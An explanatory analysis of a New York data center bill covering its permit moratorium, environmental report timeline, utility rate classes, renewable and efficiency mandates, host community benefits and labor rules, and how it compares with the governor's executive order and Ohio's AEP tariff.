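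The ban's exemptions do not apply to the hearing rule. Read literally, the rule would stop DEC from renewing an existing data center's air permit until the operator had held a hearing in the place where the data center "is to be constructed", which makes little sense for a data center that is already built. The rule is an obvious candidate for a chapter amendment, a change that the governor and legislative leaders agree on as a condition of signing. Greenberg Traurig reported that Gonzalez expected chapter amendments to the bill.

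### The environmental impact report

DEC would write its statewide report in consultation with DPS, the Department of Health, NYISO and the Environmental Facilities Corporation, which finances water projects. The report must cover existing data centers, active proposals and likely growth. Its required contents include:

- the electricity that data centers use, where it comes from, and how much of it is discounted or subsidized
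- water use, including losses to evaporation, the temperature of discharges, and effects on local water bills
- greenhouse gases, air and water pollution, and electronic waste
- noise, at regular intervals from the property line out to half a mile
- the use of farmland, and whether developers are reusing public land that already has buildings on it
- health and pollution effects on disadvantaged communities and Indigenous nations within ten miles
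- public money that data centers receive, including tax breaks

DEC must also recommend any new laws and regulations it finds necessary. Kelles noted that the governor's order does not list electronic waste, farmland or public health among the subjects for its own study.

This is a lot to find out in 18 months. Companies hold much of the information, and Article 31 gives DEC no new power to demand it and no money for the work. DEC can ask developers for figures when they apply for permits, but operators of existing data centers with few permits have less reason to cooperate.

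DEC must post a draft for at least 120 days of public comment. It must also hold in-person hearings in at least five of the nine regions that the bill names, from western New York to Long Island.

### Why would the ban end before the report is due?

If Hochul signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the main dates would be as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2026 | The ban and the hearing rule begin |
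| 20 September 2027 | Last day to hold a hearing for a permit on the first day after the ban |
| 20 December 2027 | DEC may issue permits again |
| 21 February 2028 | Last day to post the draft report and still allow 120 days of comment |
| 20 June 2028 | Final report due |

The report is due six months after the ban ends, and even a public draft might not be out for the first two of those months. DEC could finish early, but to publish the final report before the ban ended, it would have to post the draft by about 22 August 2027, eight months after the signing. That seems unlikely for a study this broad, and the state's earlier study of cryptocurrency mining came out late.

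DEC would have to judge applications in those months mostly under existing environmental rules. It could not easily delay decisions until June, because the normal permit deadlines would apply. Later regulations might change how a data center operates, but they would be unlikely to move one already built on farmland.

The wait for new legislation would probably be longer than six months. The Legislature usually finishes its session in early June, so a report published on 20 June 2028 would miss that year's session, and lawmakers might not act on it until 2029. They could extend the ban in the meantime, but to avoid a gap they would have to vote during the 2027 session or in a special session before December, quite possibly without having seen a draft of the report.

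The sponsors do not appear to have explained the mismatch in public. Barrett told The New Pine Plains Herald that she wanted "to be able to take a year and have the state understand the impacts", which seems to assume that the study would fit inside the pause. State Senator Jeremy Zellner had hoped for a longer pause but said this one would allow time for better study, according to BTPM (2026). Gonzalez described a broader aim in an interview carried by News From The States. She wanted the state to have the right "infrastructure and processes" to protect communities from higher bills and environmental harm. The hearing rule would serve part of that aim even if the report came late.

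The gap probably arose from the compromise over the length of the halt. JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits* explained that the earlier bill would have frozen permits until at least 90 days after DEC issued new regulations and the PSC took its own required steps, so a late study would have prolonged the halt. The negotiators replaced this with a fixed year. Kelles later welcomed that the governor's pause would last until the state had completed its review.

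Cuddy & Feder asked whether the state could achieve most of the bill's goals administratively, without a moratorium. The gap between the end of the ban and DEC's final report makes that question harder for supporters to answer, since DEC could write the same report while it continued to issue permits. Supporters' best reply is that the pause would still limit how many projects are approved under the old rules and give DEC a year's head start on the research. Lawmakers could close the gap by amending the bill to extend the ban until DEC publishes the final report.

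## Who would pay for the electricity and water that data centers use?

The bill would put large data centers in their own group of utility customers and charge that group the full cost of serving it, including any rise in power prices that the data centers cause. New York's utilities already charge new customers for much of the equipment they need, so the equipment charge would mostly tighten existing practice. The charge for rising prices would be new, and the state has no established way to calculate it.

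### How do utilities recover their costs now?

Most electric bills in New York have two parts. Supply charges pay for the power, which utilities buy on the wholesale market and resell without profit. Delivery charges pay for the wires, substations and repair crews.

When a utility asks to raise its delivery rates, the PSC decides how much the utility may collect in a year to cover operating costs and taxes, gradually recover what it has invested, and give its investors a return. The commissioners then approve how to divide that total among service classifications, which are groups of customers with the same rates and terms, such as households or large factories. A cost study usually guides the split, based on how many customers each group has and how much power the group draws at busy times.

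Households can end up paying for a data center through this division of costs. For example, a utility might strengthen a regional power line to serve a new data center. Because the line also serves other customers nearby, the cost study may treat it as shared equipment and assign part of the cost to households, even though the old line was good enough for them.

Existing rules prevent some of this. The New York Public Service Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026), which opened a proceeding on large electricity users in February, described a "beneficiary pays" principle under which new customers pay for grid upgrades that directly benefit them. At National Grid, one of the main upstate utilities, a developer pays a "contribution in aid of construction". The developer must pay about 10% of the project's cost before engineering and design can begin, and the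 utility deducts that payment from the final contribution if the project proceeds.

But people can easily dispute who "directly" benefits from a line that serves a whole region, and a one-time payment for construction does not address the price of power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, has also raised concerns about New York's rules. According to *Large Load FERC Show Cause Order*, a NYISO presentation (Gilbraith and Stuart, 2026), FERC worries that other customers will have to cover the cost of network upgrades if the large electricity users that cause them do not pay.

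### What would the bill change?

Section 3 of the bill covers electricity and gas, and section 4 covers water. Gas matters mainly for data centers that want to generate their own power. Each utility would have to create a separate service classification for large data centers and remove them from its existing ones. Unlike the moratorium, these sections make no exception for data centers that are already running or under construction.

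Under the text the New York State Senate published, the new group would have to cover:

- the cost of serving it, including upgrades, operations and administration
- the return that the utility's investors earn on that equipment
- what the new rules cost the PSC, DPS and affected municipalities
- for electricity and gas, what the bill's community benefits program costs the two state agencies to carry out

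The bill assigns these costs "entirely among such classification" but does not specify how to divide them within the group. If a utility served three large data centers and built a new substation for one of them, the other two could pay for part of it. The PSC could prevent this by charging each data center for its own upgrades, and the requirement that rates be "just and reasonable" is a good reason to do so.

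Utilities would also have to protect other customers from increases in surcharges and fixed monthly charges. In context, this seems to mean increases that data centers cause. But the wording is loose enough that someone could argue it bars any increase in those charges, a reading utilities would oppose.

The PSC, in coordination with NYISO, would also have to set a price adjustment, updated every year, to charge large data centers for any increase in "commodity prices" attributable to them after the bill takes effect. The commodity is electricity or gas in section 3 and water in section 4. For electricity and gas, the adjustment also includes transmission fees.

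Finally, DPS may, but does not have to, write regulations on financial surety, meaning insurance, a bond, a letter of credit or some other guarantee that the utility will be paid.

The water rules may be harder to apply than the electricity rules. The PSC regulates private water companies, but it does not normally set the rates of city and town systems, which supply many data centers. The bill would require those municipal systems to file a data center classification with the PSC too. It does not clearly cover the regional water authorities that supply much of the Buffalo and Rochester areas, because its rate sections mention only private companies and municipalities. The section on DEC's report lists water authorities separately from municipal systems, which suggests that the drafters knew the difference.

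The bill may also leave a gap on Long Island, where the Long Island Power Authority, a public body, sets its own rates. The bill orders the authority to copy the community benefits program but has no similar instruction about a separate rate class.

### How would the state enforce the new rates?

The PSC could not approve a utility's rate change unless the proposal included both the data center classification and the price adjustment. This gives utilities a strong incentive to comply, because most large ones ask for higher rates every few years. The requirement would have little effect on a town water department that does not need the PSC's approval.

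All the new classifications and adjustments must be in place by 1 June 2030. A utility that did not need a rate change could wait until near that date, so a data center that opened in early 2028 might spend two years under the old rates.

The rule applies to every utility, including small ones that will probably never serve a large data center. It may also cover rate requests already pending when the governor signs. The bill bars approval of changes "requested by" a utility "after the effective date", and that last phrase could apply to either the request or the approval. Major rate cases in New York usually take about eleven months, so a utility halfway through one might have to revise its proposal.

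### What would this do to a household's bill?

In a hypothetical example, a utility spends $100 million on a substation and power line for a single 100 MW data center. The upgrade costs $12 million a year, including repayment, a return for investors, taxes and maintenance. If the utility spreads that over 500,000 households, each one pays $24 more a year, or $2 a month. Under the bill, the data center group would pay the whole $12 million, and households would pay nothing for the upgrade.

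The $24 is close to a worst case because it assumes the data center pays nothing toward the upgrade. If the data center's ordinary delivery charges already brought in $9 million a year, the households would have to cover only the remaining $3 million, or $6 each.

A data center could lower other people's bills. If its charges brought in $15 million a year, the extra $3 million would help pay for the rest of the grid. The New York Public Service Commission wants to explore this possibility and may consider rules meant to make new large electricity users reduce everyone's rates. The bill makes data centers pay the cost of serving them, but it does not specify whether that cost includes a share of the utility's existing lines and substations. If the commission counted only new equipment, a data center might pay less toward the shared grid than a factory of the same size.

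### What if a data center closes early?

Utilities recover the cost of a substation over decades, but a data center's owner can leave much sooner. The money the utility has not yet recovered is then a stranded cost. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) covers how other states handle this problem, including when the large customer never arrives.

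Suppose the data center in the example closes after five years, and the utility had planned to recover the $100 million in equal parts over 30 years. The utility would still have about $83 million to recover. Under the bill, any other large data centers it served would have to cover that cost, which seems unfair and might encourage them to leave as well. If it served no others, there would be nobody in the group to pay.

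The PSC would then have to decide whether the utility's investors or its other customers should pay for the substation. Households could cite the bill's requirement to "mitigate risks and impacts" to other groups. The utility would answer that it built the substation because the law required it to serve the data center, and that it was entitled to recover a reasonable investment.

Surety, such as a letter of credit, could avoid most of that dispute. If the data center had posted an $83 million letter of credit, the utility could collect the whole amount from a bank. A $30 million letter would cover a little over a third. The loss might also be less than $83 million, since another company could move in and use the same substation. Surety is one of the bill's weaker protections because regulators would decide whether to require it, how much to require and for how long.

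FERC may require large customers to contribute a minimum amount toward transmission costs, even if they use less power than planned or never open. It has asked NYISO to consider agreements with such terms, and according to the law firm White & Case, it wants customers to provide financial security for the contribution. But FERC's definition of a large load starts at 50 MW, so the bill would still matter for data centers between 20 and 50 MW.

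The New York Solar Energy Industries Association (NYSEIA), a trade group, suggested in comments to the PSC that the state require deposits from data centers like those it already requires from solar and battery developers. Those developers pay toward the estimated cost of a grid upgrade in two stages and lose their place in the queue if they miss a payment. Similar deposits would discourage speculative requests, but they would offer less protection if a data center closed five years after opening than if its developer dropped out before construction.

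### How much of a price rise do data centers cause?

The price adjustment is the most ambitious part of the bill's rate rules. In the wholesale market, NYISO generally accepts the cheapest offers from power plants first, and the most expensive offer it needs sets the price for everyone in the area. A large new customer can therefore raise the price of power for people who have not changed their use.

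Suppose, to invent another example, that New Yorkers are using 18,000 MW in a certain hour, at a price of $50 per megawatt-hour. A 300 MW data center switches on, NYISO has to use a more expensive plant, and the price rises to $51. The data center pays $15,300 for its own power in that hour, and everyone else pays $18,000 more than before. Under the bill, the data center would have to bear that $18,000 too, which would more than double its power cost for the hour. (The real effect would be smaller to the extent that other customers had bought power in advance at fixed prices.)

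The PSC or NYISO would have to estimate the $50 price with a model, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the data center. The actual price also depends on natural gas, the weather and plant outages, and an error of one dollar in this example would eliminate the charge or double it. The estimate gets harder over several years, because higher prices may lead companies to build plants that then bring prices down.

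Other new customers also make a data center's share of a price increase harder to calculate. If a data center and a semiconductor factory of the same size opened together, they might raise the price by $3, even though either one alone would have raised it by $1. The data center's share could be $1 if the model adds it first, $2 if the model adds it last, or $1.50 if the two split the increase evenly. The bill does not specify a method, and it would not charge the factory for its share.

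In textbook economics, every customer using power in that hour contributes to the high price, including a household that has run its air conditioner for years. The extra $18,000 is also mostly income for power plant owners, not an added cost of generating power. On this view, the adjustment is more a decision that the newcomer should pay than a finding about who caused a cost. Lawmakers could reasonably make that choice, since most households can do little about their power use when a data center opens nearby. But the PSC would need to defend its numbers against companies with plenty of money for lawyers and economists.

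NYSEIA says that the cost of grid upgrades is relatively easy to assign, but that New York has no clearly defined method for assessing how large loads affect supply costs. It thinks a dedicated service class could make supply costs easier to allocate. It would also like data centers to bring their own clean power or help pay for the state's clean energy programs, which would mean more business for its members.

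Data centers and cryptocurrency mines have already raised other customers' electricity bills in parts of upstate New York. Some municipal utilities there receive a fixed amount of cheap hydropower from the New York Power Authority, a state-owned power company, and buy more expensive power when that runs out. When the data centers and mines moved in, the utilities had to buy more of the expensive power, and all of their customers shared the cost. In 2018 the PSC approved special rates to protect existing customers. The effect was fairly easy to see because each utility knew how much cheap power it had and how much extra it was buying, but the statewide market has no fixed line between cheap and expensive power.

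NYISO has proposed a way to prevent some of the price increases instead of dividing them up afterward. In the July plan that Gilbraith and Stuart presented, certain loads of 50 MW or more could connect before the state had enough power plants or transmission for them, but only if they agreed to interruptions. They could bid no more than $200 per megawatt-hour, so the market would generally cut them off before prices went much higher. They would also pay a monthly fee:

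Fee = the load in kilowatts × the grid's reserve margin × the local capacity price

The reserve margin is the spare generating capacity the state requires above its expected peak, and the capacity price is what power plants earn for being available. For example, if the margin were 25% and the price were $5 per kilowatt a month, a 100 MW data center would pay $125,000 a month. NYISO would credit the money to the companies that supply power to customers, in proportion to their customers' use. The PSC could return money from the bill's price adjustment in a similar way. That would fill another gap in the bill, which requires data centers to bear the increase but does not explain how other customers would get their money back.

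These details may change because FERC still has to decide on the large-load proposals that major grid operators filed on 16 November (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

The division of power between the state and federal governments could also cause trouble, because the bill would base a state charge on prices in a federally regulated market. In October, FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states, including New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that one reason was that PJM's rules for cutting off large loads would intrude on state jurisdiction. This suggests that states have real authority over these customers, but it does not settle whether a state may charge them for a change in the wholesale price.

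### How does Ohio charge data centers?

Ohio's approach relies more on contracts. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ordered AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and much of the rest of the state, to create a special tariff for data centers. The order resulted from a settlement (PUCO, 2025). The settlement's backers included the utility, PUCO's staff and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents households, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*.

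The tariff's main terms, as the law firm Vorys and JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge* described them, are much more specific than the New York bill's.

| | New York bill | AEP Ohio tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers covered | 20 MW or more, new and existing | Over 25 MW, new or expanding |
| Minimum bill | None specified | Up to 85% of contracted capacity |
| Contract | None specified | At least 8 years, after up to 4 years of growth |
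| Fee for leaving early | None specified | Three years of minimum charges |
| Financial guarantee | Optional | Collateral, with stricter terms for companies with weaker finances |
| Effect on power prices | Yearly adjustment | Not one of the tariff's main terms |

AEP Ohio bases the minimum bill on demand, not total electricity use. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, the minimum depends on either the customer's contracted capacity or its highest monthly demand over the past 11 months.

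Suppose the 100 MW data center in the household example pays $10 a month for each kilowatt of demand. At full size it would pay $12 million a year, exactly enough for its upgrade. If business is poor and its demand falls to 40 MW, it would pay $4.8 million a year without a minimum charge, or $10.2 million with an 85% minimum. The fee for leaving early would be $30.6 million, well short of the $83 million left after five years.

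Ohio has had to add to the tariff since then. In April 2026, the regulator also allowed AEP Ohio to set a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). In August, PUCO (2026) announced another order directing the utility to protect other customers from data centers' effects on energy prices. Ohio began with the easier problem of paying for equipment and took up power prices a year later, while the New York bill would require regulators to deal with both at once.

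Other states are moving in the same direction, including New Jersey, where lawmakers sent the governor a data center tariff bill this summer. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, which issued a model tariff for large loads in 2026, found broad agreement that customers should pay the costs they cause. But FERC commissioner David Rosner considered consumer protections "inadequate across the country", according to an October report by Howland (2026), *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*.

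The PSC could write Ohio's minimum bills and exit fees into New York's new classification, because the bill calls for "additional terms of service" that reduce the risk to other customers. It could probably do the same without the bill, because existing law lets utilities group customers by how much energy they use, what they use it for, or any other reasonable consideration. The bill would add a legal duty to create the separate group and a deadline for doing it.

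## What else would the bill require of data centers after the pause?

Sections 6 to 10 of the bill set rules on energy, payments to host communities and construction, with no end date. These rules would affect many more data centers than the moratorium, because most have size thresholds well below 20 MW and some apply to data centers already operating.

| Peak demand | Requirement | Which data centers |
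|---|---|---|
| 1 MW or more | Meet state energy efficiency goals | New and existing |
| 5 MW or more | Get a rising share of electricity from renewable sources | New and existing |
| 5 MW or more | Generate as much renewable power on site as is feasible | New and existing |
| 5 MW or more | Pay prevailing wages, use apprentices, and build with American iron and steel | New construction, and expansions that bring a site to 5 MW or more |
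| 20 MW or more | Pay for a host community program | New, and expansions that add 20 MW or more |

A new 20 MW data center would have to meet all of these requirements and pay the separate utility rates. The bill's text applies the efficiency goals to data centers of 1 MW or more, although the sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill to Address Sustainability, Energy* (2026), gave the threshold as 5 MW.

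### How much renewable power would a data center need?

A data center of 5 MW or more would have to get at least a third of its electricity from renewable sources from 2030 through 2034, two thirds from 2035 through 2039, and 90% from 2040 on. An independent verifier acceptable to the PSC would check the figures every year.

A data center that draws 80 MW on average uses 80 × 8,760 hours = 700,800 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. It would need:

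| Years | Renewable share | Renewable electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030–2034 | One third | 233,600 MWh |
| 2035–2039 | Two thirds | 467,200 MWh |
| 2040 onward | 90% | 630,720 MWh |

Over a year, solar panels in New York produce on average about 15% of what they could produce in full sun. Meeting the 2040 requirement with solar alone would therefore take about 480 MW of panels. The Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, estimated in *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*, its memo against the bill, that solar needs 4 to 8 acres per megawatt. At that rate, this one data center would need three to six square miles of panels.

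The bill counts wind, solar and hydropower as renewable, but not nuclear power. The Business Council objected that the state's climate law called for a zero-emission grid by 2040, not an all-renewable one. A data center that ran entirely on nuclear power would fit that target and still violate the bill. The objection is strong if the aim is to cut emissions, especially since nuclear plants run day and night, as data centers do. It may also matter to Hochul, who in 2025 directed the New York Power Authority to develop a new nuclear plant.

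### Would the rule add renewable power to the grid?

The bill's renewable power rule might not lead to new power plants. The text that the New York State Senate published lets a data center procure its renewable power "whether through contract or on-site generation", and it does not require the contract to be with a new plant. Stream's plan to run its campus in the town of Alabama on existing hydropower from Niagara Falls might satisfy the rule through 2040 and beyond.

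For example, suppose an existing hydroelectric dam sells 630,720 MWh a year to utilities that serve households, and the 80 MW data center outbids them for it. The dam produces no more power than before, so the utilities have to replace what they lost. If they used natural gas plants, which emit about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per MWh, emissions would rise by about 250,000 tons a year. The data center would count as 90% renewable, but emissions would be as high as if it had bought the gas power itself. A contract that paid for a new wind farm would avoid most of that increase.

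Environmental groups had asked for the stricter version. Earthjustice's *BeYONCE* (short for "Bring Your Own New Clean Energy") called for data centers to produce their own renewable power and add new supply to the grid. Gonzalez evidently knew of the problem too. The original text of one of her earlier bills, posted on the New York State Senate's page for *Senate Bill S6394A* (2025), included a finding that power purchase agreements between utilities and data centers "may not directly reduce emissions tied to the data center".

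Greenberg Traurig also noted that the bill does not address renewable energy credits. Each credit certifies that a plant generated one MWh of renewable power, and the plant's owner can sell it separately from the power. If the PSC accepted credits from old plants and each credit cost $5, the 80 MW data center could meet the 2030 requirement for about $1.2 million a year. At $50 per MWh, its electricity would cost about $35 million a year, so the credits would add around 3%.

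The bill also does not require the renewable power to be generated when the data center uses electricity. A data center could buy enough solar power to cover 90% of its yearly consumption and still depend on gas plants every winter night.

The PSC could try to close some of these gaps by accepting only verification that counts new plants or matches supply to demand hour by hour. A data center operator would probably argue that the Legislature left those conditions out. Until someone settles the point, it is too early to count on the "90 percent renewable power by 2040" that Alliance for Green Economy welcomed in *New York Lawmakers Pass Sweeping Data Center Moratorium*.

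### How much could a data center generate on site?

The second renewable rule would require a data center to get as much of its energy from on-site systems as is "technologically, environmentally, and practically feasible". This rule is more likely than the first to produce new power, since most on-site systems would be new. It has no phase-in, so it would apply as soon as the governor signed the bill.

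Rooftop solar would usually supply only a small share of a data center's power. TeraWulf's proposed building in Lansing has about 332,000 square feet of floor space. If all of that were on one story, the roof might hold 4 MW of solar panels, which would produce about 0.6 MW on average. The project could draw up to 300 MW, so the panels would supply about 0.2% of its maximum demand.

The Business Council warned that a 20 MW data center could need more than 500 acres for an adequate solar farm, which would be infeasible in many places. That figure is right for a data center that gets all of its power from solar panels, but the bill does not require that. An owner with no spare land would only have to do what was feasible on the roof and parking lot. The bill does not specify whether owners who have spare land, or could buy some, must use it for solar panels, or whether "practically" feasible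 takes cost into account.

### What are the efficiency goals?

The New York State Energy Research and Development Authority (NYSERDA) would have one year to set "reasonable energy consumption efficiency goals" for the design and operation of data centers, and would update them annually. It would work with the PSC, NYISO and the state's Climate Action Council. The 1 MW threshold is low enough to include some data centers that banks and hospitals run for their own use.

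The bill does not specify a measure of efficiency. The industry usually uses power usage effectiveness, the total electricity a data center uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. At a ratio of 1.4, the 80 MW data center would use about 57 MW for its computers and the other 23 MW mainly for cooling. Lowering the ratio to 1.2 would save about 11 MW, or 100,000 MWh a year.

The goals must also cover the reuse of waste heat. The Business Council argued that this is practical only for the largest data centers, and only if someone nearby wants low-temperature heat. This objection applies to many existing sites. The heat is warm enough for a greenhouse or, with heat pumps, a group of buildings, but piping it several miles is expensive. Developers also often choose sites away from homes, partly to avoid noise complaints. Since the goals must be "reasonable", NYSERDA could excuse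 data centers with no customer for their heat.

The goals must align with the benchmarks in the state's 2019 climate law. NY Renews (2026), a coalition of climate groups, complained that Hochul had weakened the state's climate mandates in the same session that produced the data center bill. The bill cites the law as enacted in 2019, so lawyers could dispute whether the original benchmarks or the weaker ones apply. Either way, NYSERDA would have to turn statewide targets into standards for individual buildings.

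### When would operators have to comply?

The Business Council reads the bill's goals as mandates. It is probably right, because the bill sets deadlines for meeting them, which would make little sense if they were voluntary. Data centers already operating when the bill takes effect would have "two years to comply", and those that open during the following year would have one year.

The bill does not specify when the two years begin. If Hochul signed it on 20 December 2026 and NYSERDA took the full year to set the goals, existing operators might have until December 2028 if the period ran from the signing, or December 2029 if it ran from the announcement of the goals. The earlier date would leave them one year to replace cooling equipment they may have expected to use for another decade.

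The bill gives no compliance period for data centers that open more than a year after it takes effect, perhaps because lawmakers assumed that these would meet the goals from their first day. But the compliance periods are the only language that makes the goals binding, so the owner of a later data center could argue that meeting them is optional. Most of the large projects that the moratorium delays would fall into this group.

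The efficiency and renewable sections also contain no penalties, and the bill gives neither the PSC nor NYSERDA new power to fine a data center or cut off its electricity for missing a target. The PSC can penalize a utility that disobeys its orders, but a data center is normally a utility's customer. The state might have to ask a court to order compliance.

### What would host communities receive?

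The owner of each new large data center would have to pay for a program that includes the heat pumps, solar panels and batteries for residents. The program could also fund local broadband, drinking water systems, transmission lines or publicly owned renewable energy. It would be compulsory, unlike the state's community framework. The owner would also have to protect local water and sewer systems.

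The PSC would have to open a proceeding on the program within 90 days, or by 20 March 2027 if Hochul signed the bill on 20 December, but it would have no deadline for finishing. In setting the amounts, it would consider factors including the number of utility customers in the community, expected demand and residents' wishes. Low- and moderate-income households and disadvantaged communities would get priority. Owners would have to submit audited accounts of the fund every year.

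The bill contains only a list of factors for setting the benefits, although Greenberg Traurig described the benefits as "formula-driven". The bill sets no minimum or maximum and does not specify whether an owner pays once or every year.

The town of Alabama has perhaps 700 homes. If the PSC required Stream to install $40,000 worth of equipment in each, the total would be $28 million, only about 0.14% of the campus's estimated $19.4 billion cost. Residents would benefit greatly.

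The home upgrades would do little for the grid, though. The findings in the Homegrown Energy Act, an earlier bill published by the New York State Senate, described such upgrades as a way for data centers to "offset their energy footprint". Rewiring America (2026), a nonprofit that promotes electric homes, likewise argued that household equipment could free up or supply enough capacity to meet data centers' growing demand. That may be possible across a whole state or country, but if each of Alabama's 700 homes could supply 5 kilowatts from solar panels and batteries when the grid was busiest, the total would be 3.5 MW, less than 1% of what the 500 MW campus would draw. Heat pumps also save electricity only where they replace electric heaters or inefficient air conditioners. In a rural house that now burns oil or propane, a heat pump would increase electricity use, even if it lowered the family's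 total energy bill.

New Jersey has tried to spread such upgrades more widely. According to Canary Media, its Data Center Fair Share Act could lower bills for households across the state and would give participating data centers priority in the interconnection queue. New York's bill limits the home upgrades to the host community and does not offer developers a faster connection in return.

Some of the permitted spending could also benefit the data center itself, because the bill's definition of community infrastructure includes measures to reduce the data center's own noise and pollution. An owner might ask to count a sound barrier as community infrastructure even if the town would have required it anyway. The PSC could refuse, but the bill does not require it to.

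The water requirement is stricter. An owner must pay for all appropriate measures to "fully prevent" harm such as water pollution, shortages and strain on sewers, except for harm that the new water rates already cover. The bill suggests closed-loop cooling, which TeraWulf has already proposed in Lansing. Air-cooled loops generally need more electricity, so a data center that uses them to limit its water use might find the efficiency goals harder to meet.

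Expansions count only if they add at least 20 MW. The bill does not combine successive expansions, so an owner could add 15 MW at a time and perhaps never owe anything.

### What are the labor and steel rules?

Anyone building a data center of 5 MW or more would have to pay prevailing wages, the hourly pay and benefits that the state sets for each construction trade in each area, usually from union contracts. New York mainly applies these rates to public works and to private projects with substantial public subsidies. A 2023 law also requires them when utilities dig up public streets, so the Business Council slightly overstated the change when it said the bill would be the first to impose them on private projects that receive no state or local aid. Extending the rule to whole private buildings would still be a big step.

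The wage rule would not apply to a project under a project labor agreement, a contract with construction unions that sets the terms of work before hiring begins. Only contractors that sign the agreement can work on the project. The unions negotiate the pay, so an owner would be unlikely to save much money by using one of these agreements. The apprenticeship and steel rules would still apply.

Owners must require apprenticeship agreements, or other training in industries that have no apprenticeship programs. They only have to "consider" programs that recruit local or disadvantaged workers, so the bill does not guarantee construction jobs to people who live nearby.

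Unlike the moratorium, the labor section has no exemption for projects already under construction. A contractor halfway through a job could face higher wage rates on the day the governor signed the bill, although a court might decide that the rule covers only later work. The section also requires prevailing wages for "building service work", which includes cleaning and security, but doesn't specify whether this requirement continues after the data center opens.

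The iron and steel rule is confusing. One sentence requires material made "in whole or substantial part" in the United States, while the next requires every step of manufacturing, from melting to coating, to take place there. The Business Council's summary refers to structural steel, but the bill covers any iron or steel "used or supplied for construction". It is unclear whether that includes transformers and backup generators, which contain a lot of steel. The bill provides no waiver for products that American factories do not make or cannot deliver in time.

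The state labor commissioner, or the comptroller in New York City, could investigate violations of the labor section and order back pay, with interest and a penalty of up to 25% of the amount owed. If a contractor underpaid 200 workers by $5 an hour for 1,000 hours each, it would owe them $1 million in back pay and could face a penalty of up to $250,000. The same procedure would apply to the steel rule, but because the penalty is based on unpaid wages, it is unclear how officials would calculate a fine for using foreign steel.

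## How does the governor's existing pause differ from the bill?

Executive Order No. 62, which Governor Hochul signed on 14 July 2026, already keeps DEC from acting on most new applications for data centers of 50 MW or more. It covers fewer data centers than the bill would, and it sets no binding rules for the period after the pause. But it is stricter in that it has no exemption for projects under construction and could last longer than the bill's one year, because it ends only when the state finishes a study.

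### Which applications are on hold?

The order directs DEC to hold applications "in abeyance", so DEC neither approves nor rejects them. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) and the alert from Davis Wright Tremaine, an application is on hold if:

- the data center consumes, or could consume, 50 MW or more
- the developer needs the approval to build or expand it
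- the approval is discretionary, meaning that DEC has to use its judgment rather than just check that the applicant has met fixed requirements
- DEC had not determined by 14 July that the application was complete

An application is complete when DEC has the documents it needs for a full review, though DEC can still reject it. For a project with serious environmental effects, those documents usually include a draft environmental impact statement, which can take a year or more to prepare. A developer that filed its first papers in the spring probably missed the cutoff.

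Before DEC treats any application as complete, it can require the applicant to state in writing whether the application relates to a data center. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, considered this one of the order's most important provisions. Developers often apply through subsidiaries with uninformative names, and plans for a data center can closely resemble those for a warehouse. A false answer would also give DEC grounds to revoke the permit.

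The order excludes facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also excludes Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities that is building a shared computing center. DEC would be unlikely to extend the research exclusion to an AI company's campus on the grounds that training new models is partly experimental, because that reasoning could exempt much of the industry.

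The bill's exclusions differ from those of the governor's pause, although DLA Piper described them as the same. The New York State Legislature's *A. 11560* excludes manufacturing but has no exception for hospitals or schools, and its research exception covers only public institutions. Few hospitals or universities need 20 MW for computing, so the difference is probably small in practice.

### How long will the pause last?

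The governor's pause is usually described as lasting "up to a year", including in ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) and the law firm alert Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*. The governor's office has also said it expects the process to conclude within a year.

But the order holds applications until DPS submits its findings and a final generic environmental impact statement (GEIS), a formal study of a whole class of projects. Davis Wright Tremaine found no deadline for the GEIS in the order. Kosek and Lee wrote that DPS must submit it within 12 months, but called the one-year figure "a target" in the same alert. The confusion may come partly from a separate PSC proceeding on large electricity users, which the order relies on and which has deadlines.

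The pause lasts until DPS finishes the study, so "up to a year" is a forecast. Even if DPS had a 12-month deadline, the pause would not automatically end on 14 July 2027, because DEC would keep holding the applications if DPS finished late.

The forecast is possible but tight. Under SEQRA, the state's environmental review law, DPS must publish a draft, allow at least 30 days for comments, respond to them in a final version, and then wait at least 10 days before issuing findings. The order also requires a public hearing. If DPS published the draft on 1 March 2027, took comments for 60 days and spent two months on the final version, it could issue findings around 10 July. A draft published in May would almost certainly be too late.

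The GEIS must cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise, and disproportionate effects on disadvantaged communities. It could also make some projects easier to approve, because under SEQRA a later project that meets the conditions in a GEIS and its findings may need little or no further environmental review. The bill's statewide report would probably not have that effect, because the bill does not make it a SEQRA document.

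### What else did Hochul order?

Several state agencies must also work on what data centers should pay and how they should connect to the grid. Most of this work consists of making recommendations, and the agencies could finish all of it without imposing a new duty on any data center.

The Community Investment Framework is the most detailed part so far. Empire State Development (ESD), the state's economic development agency, is writing it to help towns negotiate with developers. Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) describes the outline ESD released in July, which includes a model agreement; standards for noise, design, labor and public reporting; and a community fund that could pay for things like water pipes, housing, schools and childcare.

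ESD's outline recommends that a developer contribute $1 million for each megawatt of expected demand. For Stream's 500 MW campus in the town of Alabama, that would be $500 million, which is about 2.6% of the estimated construction cost and more than $250,000 for each resident of the town. Hodgson Russ noted that the recommended amounts are significantly higher than those in typical host community agreements.

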